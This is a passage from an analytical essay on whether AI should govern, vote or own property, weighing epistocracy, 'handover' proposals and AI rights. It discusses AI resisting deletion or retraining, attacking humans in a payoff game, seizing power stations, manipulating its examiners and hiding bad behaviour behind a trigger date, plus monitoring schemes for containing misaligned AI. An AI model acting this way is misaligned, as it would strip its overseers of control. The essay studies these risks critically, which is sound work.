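David Estlund, another philosopher, had already criticized the argument for epistocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others what governments should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who is right about a patient's diet still has no right to impose it. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that every reasonable citizen could accept, and reasonable citizens disagree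 about who is wise. *Who May Command* (2026), published by GARP, an association of risk managers, applies a similar principle to AI, arguing that an AI's capability does not give it legitimate authority.

Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough either. A coin toss would also treat the villagers as equals, so democracy has to make better decisions than chance.

Brennan replies that he doesn't need to prove that experts have a right to rule, only that incompetent people have no right to rule others. This reply is less useful to supporters of AI government, because voters, like jurors, would need only to be competent, not the best judges available. A court doesn't dismiss careful jurors because a law professor would judge better. Voters don't become incompetent just because AI surpasses them, although they might if government became too complicated to follow even with AI's help.

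### Does it matter that the ruler is not a person?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because it keeps people from being one another's inferiors. If he is right, rule by AI might be less objectionable than rule by an expert. Drivers obey traffic lights without feeling humiliated. But engineers programmed the lights, and the council can order changes. If nobody could change the lights, drivers would be stuck with the engineers' priorities.

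An AI without interests would still need priorities. Take two policies with these effects on people's incomes:

| Policy | Poorer half | Richer half | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 32 | 40 | 36 |

Policy A gives the higher average income. Policy B is better if an extra unit of income matters more than about 1.7 times as much to the poorer half as to the richer half. An AI could forecast the effects of both policies perfectly, but it could not work out from those forecasts how much weight to give the poorer half's income. Some philosophers think there is a correct weight, which a superintelligence might discover. Estlund's objection applies even then, because he is willing to assume the expert is correct.

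In 2016, the legal scholar John Danaher extended Estlund's objection to cover rule by algorithms. He argued that if citizens can't understand how a system reaches its decisions, they can't judge whether its reasons are acceptable. Human rulers hide their reasons too, but citizens can at least follow a human argument when they hear one.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, doubts that an AI could be neutral. He describes every person, group and AI as a coalition of competing wills, and argues that no single force can be trusted with authority over all of them and that any permanent settlement would create permanent losers. This is a good reason to distrust an AI that claims to speak for humanity, but a weaker objection to an AI with a limited job, since a court also creates losers but leaves them free to campaign for a different law.

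Citizens can answer Estlund's question if they appoint the AI and can dismiss it. Britain gave its central bank control of interest rates in 1997, and few people think this ended democracy, because Parliament can take the power back.

### Alexander's case for handover

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended handover in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think that AI aligned with those interests might serve them best if it were in control. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, explains that Alexander distinguishes this view from successionism, which holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense.

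Alexander treats the state as a service provider. People want safe streets, working hospitals and a fair hearing in a dispute, and on this view it matters little whether a human provides them. If AI may drive the buses because it drives better than people, it may also run the transport department if it does that better, and there is no obvious level of government where this reasoning stops applying.

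He describes five versions of handover, which range from a limited guardian to a full ruler.

| Version | What the name suggests | What voters might keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kemalist AI | A guardian that steps in only to protect the constitution | Ordinary elections and laws |
| President Claude | An AI chief executive | A parliament, and perhaps the power to dismiss the AI |
| Parliament of Angels | Many AI systems that govern together | Perhaps some choice over who sits |
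| Night Watchman | AI that prevents violence and otherwise leaves people alone | Most decisions that don't involve force |
| God | AI that arranges the world as it thinks best | Whatever the AI allows |

According to Teslo (2026) in *Handing over humanity*, Alexander seems to prefer the last version. Once people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

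Even an AI that only guards democracy may be less limited than it looks. Turkey's army saw itself as the protector of Atatürk's secular republic. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and later returned power to civilians, but it decided for itself when the republic was in danger. After the first coup, the military regime hanged the prime minister it had deposed. An AI built to protect democracy against the AI's own operators would also need somebody to decide what counts as a threat, and if the AI decided that alone, it would have final authority over everything important.

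The comparison with services also overlooks that citizens can't easily switch to a different criminal law the way a dissatisfied passenger can switch buses. The state decides which services to provide, who pays for them and who goes to prison, and the intrinsic defence of democracy concerns disputes over those decisions. Alexander's argument is much stronger for running a transport department than for deciding whether the country should build roads or railways.

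Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but he also wants to keep open a "plan C", in which responsible AI companies race ahead, use their lead to make the AI safer, and release it as late as they can. Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to a small group trusting itself to build dangerous AI before its rivals do. This matters for handover because the group that built the AI would probably also decide whether it was good enough to rule.

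### Consent and self-determination

Teslo, a scientist and writer, heard a more resigned case for handing government over to AI. Three weeks after she moved to San Francisco, someone who builds AI at a leading company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and that it was at least better than everybody dying. Based on her impressions as a newcomer rather than a survey, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies supports some form of handover, and that the share is larger among people in core jobs inside them.

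She objects that people would be well cared for but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation, and that most of humanity has never consented to this. Alexander's service argument doesn't answer her, because she objects to people losing that decision, however well they are served. Adults generally resent having even a wise parent choose their job or spouse, and citizens can value governing themselves for the same reason.

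According to the Harvard Crimson, Dean Ball complains that many people in the AI industry accept AI rule because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture and giving his own views rather than OpenAI's, discusses how people could keep control of their institutions. But Ball concedes that if companies run entirely by AI start to outperform human ones, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned. His case therefore depends partly on a forecast, whereas Teslo's would hold even if AI ran everything better.

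In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also question the forecast. They criticise writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. If they are right, an AI government would keep many of the problems of a human bureaucracy, so people would never face a choice between flawed voters and a flawless machine.

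### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed preventing the problem by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They made the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, which also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that both think giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", though they disagree about the risks and safeguards.

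In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) quotes two principles for developing superintelligence. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart it becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold. Downes, who writes about education and technology, thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

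He has a point about the first principle, since a limit that evolves could always evolve upwards. The second could constrain a developer if someone else judged the safeguards. The essay also refers to perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a way to measure progress. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. This is useful for comparing models with one another, but not with people, because even small models outperformed people at predicting text years ago. A limit relative to people would need a different test, such as whether human experts can still find the mistakes in an AI's work.

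### What Anthropic's leaders want

On 25 November, Axios reported that executives at rival companies had criticised a view common inside Anthropic, that people should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. It said critics also claimed that this would be a slippery slope towards losing free will. Dario Amodei denied wanting to "surrender human free will". He added, as Lovely quotes him, that a constant theme of his essays is "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". He was therefore denying a stronger claim than the one Axios had reported about his colleagues.

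Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He considers the Axios framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI coding assistant already lets it make some decisions. He also suggests that "top AI executives" largely meant people at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 Anthropic slide, made public by a lawsuit, describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but he doubts that the company fully approved it.

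Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. Parekh lists one co-founder, Tom Brown, among those who expect a "handoff". In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. Lovely doubts Amodei's commitment to democratic control because of this statement.

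The evidence that some people at Anthropic expect or accept a handover is stronger than the evidence that Amodei wants one. His private opinion matters less than who could stop the company if he changed his mind.

### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of handing control to AI, but he thinks its opponents have no workable plan for a world with superintelligence. A company that required people to approve every important decision would lose to a competitor that let AI decide immediately, and governments and armies face similar pressure. He argues that every alternative he has seen is either worse than handing over control or too unstable to last, and concludes that the only better plan is not to build superintelligence.

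One alternative, proposed by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is for people to keep control by using monitoring and trusted AI that stays far enough ahead of misaligned AI to contain it. Mowshowitz praises Barak's account but points out that it needs a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

*What is it to solve the alignment problem* describes a less ambitious goal than building an AI that could be trusted to rule. People might get useful work from a superintelligence they kept under control, even if it didn't share their values. Building superintelligence and giving it power are therefore separate decisions, though Mowshowitz could reply that competition would soon push people who did the first to do the second.

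But competition puts much less pressure on courts and parliaments. A country could let AI run its factories while human judges and legislators kept the final say, as long as their slowness didn't let foreign rivals defeat it. Mowshowitz's own plan also needs protection from defectors, since any country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. A ban on building it would at least be easier to police than a rule against relying on AI too much, because inspectors can find a huge data centre more easily than they can tell whether a minister thought about an AI's advice before approving it.

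### How could citizens know that an AI ruler was benevolent?

Alexander's preferred version begins only after people have determined that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo asks how they could ever know that. Testing gives limited assurance. If an AI makes 10,000 test decisions without abusing its position, testers can be 95% confident only that it would abuse it in fewer than about three in 10,000 similar cases. Even after passing that test, an AI government that made a million decisions a year could abuse its power up to about 300 times annually.

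The cases also wouldn't be similar. To test how an AI behaves once people can no longer remove it, they would first have to put it in that position. Researchers have trained models to behave well until a particular date, so a long record of good behaviour is little evidence of how an AI will behave later. GARP adds that legitimacy can't be self-certified, so asking the AI whether its rule is legitimate wouldn't settle the question.

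A superintelligence might also persuade its examiners. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* imagines an AI that discloses how much it has reasoned about a listener's mind before making its case. It has done 14 years of this reasoning but may only pick from a fixed menu of 10 million essays. That gives it at most log₂(10 million), or about 23, bits of choice, compared with about 5,000 bits if it could write 500 words freely with 1,000 plausible options for each word.

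The smaller number leaves much less room for manipulation, but perhaps still enough. If the essays' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 10 million would be more than five standard deviations above the average. People would also need an independent way to check the AI's report of its own reasoning. One reader of the post objects that current AI can't interpret its own internal workings any better than people can inspect their own neurons.

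The post also mentions a weakness that human rulers don't have. Someone who stole a copy of the AI could test arguments and tricks on it in private until one worked, then use the same one on the AI in office.

### Could people take power back?

If citizens can't be certain in advance that an AI would govern well, they need to be able to reverse a decision to let it govern. An expiry date is a safeguard only if whoever must renew the arrangement remains free to refuse. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then Hitler had banned every other party, and a parliament of his supporters renewed it.

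Even a benevolent AI that never arrested its opponents could become impossible to replace. A reader of *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that preserving human institutions is probably not enough, because they can atrophy. A country could guard against this by choosing a different ministry each year to run without AI for a month, staffed by the officials who would have to take over if voters ended government by AI. That would cost money and produce some worse decisions. If the country refused to hold these drills because they had become too dangerous, voters would know they could no longer take power back.

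Organising against a hostile AI ruler would also be difficult, because opponents could not count on anonymity when they wrote to one another. Zhou found that Claude Fable 5.2 could often identify him as the author from as few as ten or twelve messages.

### May one generation bind the next?

Even a fair referendum would not settle whether to hand power to an AI permanently. People who lose an ordinary election accept the result partly because they may win the next one. If 60% voted for an irreversible handover, the other 40% would never get another chance to win, and people too young to vote would never get a say. A national referendum would also leave out foreigners, although a superintelligent ruler would probably affect them too.

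Thomas Jefferson raised the problem of future generations in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that laws and constitutions should expire after that time. Madison replied that constant renewal would make government unstable, and that the living owe something to the predecessors whose improvements they enjoy.

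Madison's reply justifies making a constitution hard to change, but not impossible to change. British voters chose to stay in the European Community in 1975, and in 2016 an electorate that included millions of people born since then was able to reverse that decision by voting to leave the European Union, whether or not it chose well. Germany's constitution also binds later generations, because it forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. But Germans born long after it was written can still dismiss their government, which people born under a permanent AI ruler could not do.

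## Could AI systems become citizens or owners?

AI systems might share power with people as voters, owners or both, instead of ruling them. Liberal democracies protect people partly because people have interests of their own, such as avoiding pain and carrying out their plans. If some AI systems came to have interests too, a liberal democracy would need a reason to ignore those interests, even if sharing power with AI sounds absurd while most people use it as a tool.

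*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that people should give certain AI systems moral consideration by 2030. Behaviour alone probably can't show whether they are right. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman describe a program that controls a virtual animal and loses points when the animal's damage sensors fire. The program could learn to protect an injured limb and search for a virtual painkiller. Biologists treat such behaviour as evidence of pain in animals, but the program might behave this way without feeling pain. A chatbot's reports of its feelings are even weaker evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

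Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, sees parallels with colonialism in the exploitation of very capable machines, and thinks these parallels matter even if machines never think as people do. The opposite mistake is also serious, since people could give up power to software that feels nothing.

### Moral status, legal personality and the vote

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Legal personality is the ability to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own a house or the duty to answer a lawsuit. The right to vote lets its holder help choose the government. Many beings and organisations have one of these without the others.

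| | Interests matter for their own sake | Can own property and sue | Votes in national elections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child | Yes | Yes, usually through an adult | No |
| Foreign resident | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Dog | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Only those of the people involved | Yes | No |
| AI system today | Disputed | No | No |

Proof that an AI could suffer would be a reason to forbid cruelty to it, but would not by itself be a reason to let it own property or vote. An AI that felt nothing might still be a useful party to a contract, as a company is.

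### Why one person, one vote would fail

Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and gives the vote to one million AI systems, whose number doubles every month. After four months, the 16 million AI voters outnumber the humans, and after a year there are more than four billion of them.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that such a majority would control welfare payments and property law. It would strain public budgets even if it did not vote. If the country had been paying every citizen $1,000 a month from a fixed budget, an equal payment to everyone would fall to about $2.40 by the end of the year, which might keep some software running but would not feed a person.

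The usual rules about who may vote wouldn't help much if AI systems could become citizens. A mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain would live through 18 years, the usual voting age, in under a week. A campaign could also create AI voters just before polling day and delete them afterwards.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what people would do if they could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. People would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, they might also require each person to share a single vote with their duplicates.

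Quotas could work if governments enforced them. If the million AI voters could increase by only 1% a year and the human population stayed the same, they would need about 231 years to match it. But a government would have to know what was running on every computer powerful enough to run a mind. Bostrom and Shulman accept that this means monitoring private computers. They suggest an AI inspector that reports any crime and then erases its memory of everything else, though citizens would have to trust whoever built it.

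A bond would protect the welfare budget better than it would protect elections. If creating and supporting each AI voter cost $1,000, matching the votes of 10 million people would cost $10 billion, far less than leading AI companies plan to spend on computing.

Vote-sharing removes the voting advantage of making exact copies. But an AI company has no vote to share, so the law would still have to decide how many votes its first system should get. The company could also build a million slightly different systems and deny that any were copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

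Giving AI systems a fixed number of seats in parliament would stop them gaining power by multiplying, but someone would still design their opinions. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating minds that want to preserve human rights and privileges, and they compare this uneasily with engineering children's genes to make them respect existing institutions. A company that can design AI voters to support human rights can also design them to support low taxes on AI companies. I think this control over their opinions is a stronger objection to AI voters than their numbers.

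Societies have an ugly history of giving equals unequal political power, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over AI systems would resemble racial supremacy. They test a rule by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. A limit on duplicate voters passes this test, but a rule that excludes AI voters simply because they are made of silicon would not. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* calls the whole approach too conservative and too closely modelled on humans. That criticism may well be right, since nobody knows how to count voters who could merge or edit one another.

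### The case for letting AI own property

Counting copies is less of a problem for property, because a thousand copies that share one bank account are no richer than a single system. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. The proposal aims to protect people, and it doesn't depend on whether AI has feelings.

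Salib and Goldstein start from the fact that AI is legally its maker's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will delete or retrain it. An AI capable of planning would expect this and have reason to resist, which gives people reason to strike first. They illustrate the danger with these payoffs.

| | People attack | People hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
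| AI holds back | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for some computing time. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001, slightly more than a surprise attack, which would also end the trade.

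This sum treats a bargain years from now as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more bargains were necessary, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each bargain is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000. Trade beats a surprise attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per bargain. With one bargain a week, an AI that saw a 5% chance each year of permanently losing its rights would gain more by attacking.

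The rights would therefore have to be very secure, but a parliament can repeal ordinary rights after any election. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, Europe's poor demanded the vote because they couldn't trust promises that the rich could cancel. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to want the vote. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign residents and foreign companies hold fairly secure property without voting, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of dealing with them. They take no firm view on votes for AI, but they oppose giving it rights to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private.

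Trade also keeps the peace only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to look after its servers so that it can use all its chips to find primes. If it is short of energy, it has an incentive to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark", because feeding and housing people uses energy it needs.

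*The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems that owned property would have reason not to undermine property law, because anyone who seized humans' property might seize theirs next. This gives humans some protection, but owners can defend their own rights while denying other people's. American settlers relied on courts to protect their land titles while their government was taking land from Native Americans.

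### Rich owners and the political system

AIs that own property could remain peaceful and still end up with most of the wealth. If they began with 1% of it, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while human wealth grew by 5%, they would own more than all humans combined after about 34 years. They could save more than people do because they have no children or retirement to pay for. They also don't have to die, so the inheritance taxes that Trammell and Patel rely on would never apply to them.

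*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls this kind of change "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans lose relative wealth, status and decision-making power without violence or catastrophe. People might be much richer, but if their governments depended on property-owning AIs for investment and tax revenue, elections could stop affecting policy.

Companies are legal persons that have political influence without having a vote. In its 2010 *Citizens United* decision, the US Supreme Court let them spend unlimited sums on political advertising, provided they did not coordinate it with candidates. Companies can also get attention without spending money, since mayors listen to their town's largest employer. In the City of London, the financial district, firms appoint voters for the local council according to the size of their workforce, and these voters outnumber the residents.

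Companies have human shareholders and directors, whom a state can tax, fine or imprison. Even so, the East India Company, which began as a group of merchants, had an army about twice the size of Britain's by 1803. The British government was able to take over its territories in 1858 because it was stronger than the company.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AI systems' rights. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could require them to disclose how they used their computing power. They argue that property makes such rules enforceable because an AI that owns something can lose it for breaking them. These rules are a good way to limit open lobbying, but they would do less to limit influence that comes from being a big customer. They also depend on officials staying independent of the owners they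 regulate.

Legal rights could also make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts routinely balance conflicting rights, and that a fair procedure could permit a shutdown. Governments already quarantine people who have done nothing wrong. Shutting down an AI can also be less final than a person's death, because the operator can save a copy and restart it if the AI wins its case.

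*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a riskier proposal to give AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computers it needs. Courts would then have less to take from a system that broke the law. The proposal also leaves open how to count copies, so a million systems with identical weights could count as one owner or a million.

### Laws against AI personality

Several American states have ruled out legal personality for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and their laws also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI "nonsentient" and bar it from marrying, owning property or managing a company. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons", but stated in a 2020 resolution on liability that AI systems have no legal personality.

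One good reason for laws that deny AI legal personhood is to keep people responsible for what their machines do. If AI could be a legal person, a company might put a dangerous business in the name of an AI with no money, and anyone the business injured could win a lawsuit and collect nothing. A legislature could prevent this by requiring insurance, but denying personhood is simpler.

A law that declares AI nonsentient is harder to defend, because it would stay in force whatever scientists discovered. Bans on legal personhood for AI may also be avoidable. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could set up an American limited liability company, write its rules so that it had to follow a program's decisions, and then leave the company. A ban might not apply, because the legal person would be the company and not the program.

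### Partnership and membership

Instead of obedient AI, Friederich proposes a partnership in which AI supports human welfare and people freely accommodate some of its preferences, such as those about market rules or kinds of art. He compares AI to an energy system, which everyone depends on and the state may either own or regulate, so a country could try his plan without first deciding whether AI should be publicly owned.

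Democracies would have to decide whether to share this AI with dictatorships. If they shared it freely, it could no longer act as a constitutional safeguard. If they refused, dictatorships would build their own, which might obey a tyrant or be beyond anyone's control. Friederich suggests offering access, and the economic growth that comes with it, to countries that adopt democratic norms and human rights. That works only if democracies build the better AI first, and he concedes that hurrying makes a catastrophic loss of control more likely.

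The partnership also has to remain voluntary. People who depend on AI the way they depend on electricity can't easily refuse what it wants, and the AI may not need anything from them. Friederich's plan would be safest if people kept enough skills and independent systems to manage without AI for a while.

The political philosopher Mathias Risse treats membership of a political community and moral equality as separate questions. He notes that democracy has always relied on devices. Athenians used a slotted stone machine to choose jurors by lot and water clocks to limit speeches. AI could be another device of this kind, but Risse has also considered how people might share political life with a superintelligence. He suggests they could rely on public reason, the idea that citizens should justify laws to one another with reasons that others could accept.

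AI systems could take part in politics without a vote. For example, a parliamentary committee could hear evidence from them and count a million copies with the same argument as one witness. The committee would still need to limit speaking time strictly, as the Athenians did, because AI persuades people largely by making more claims than people can check.
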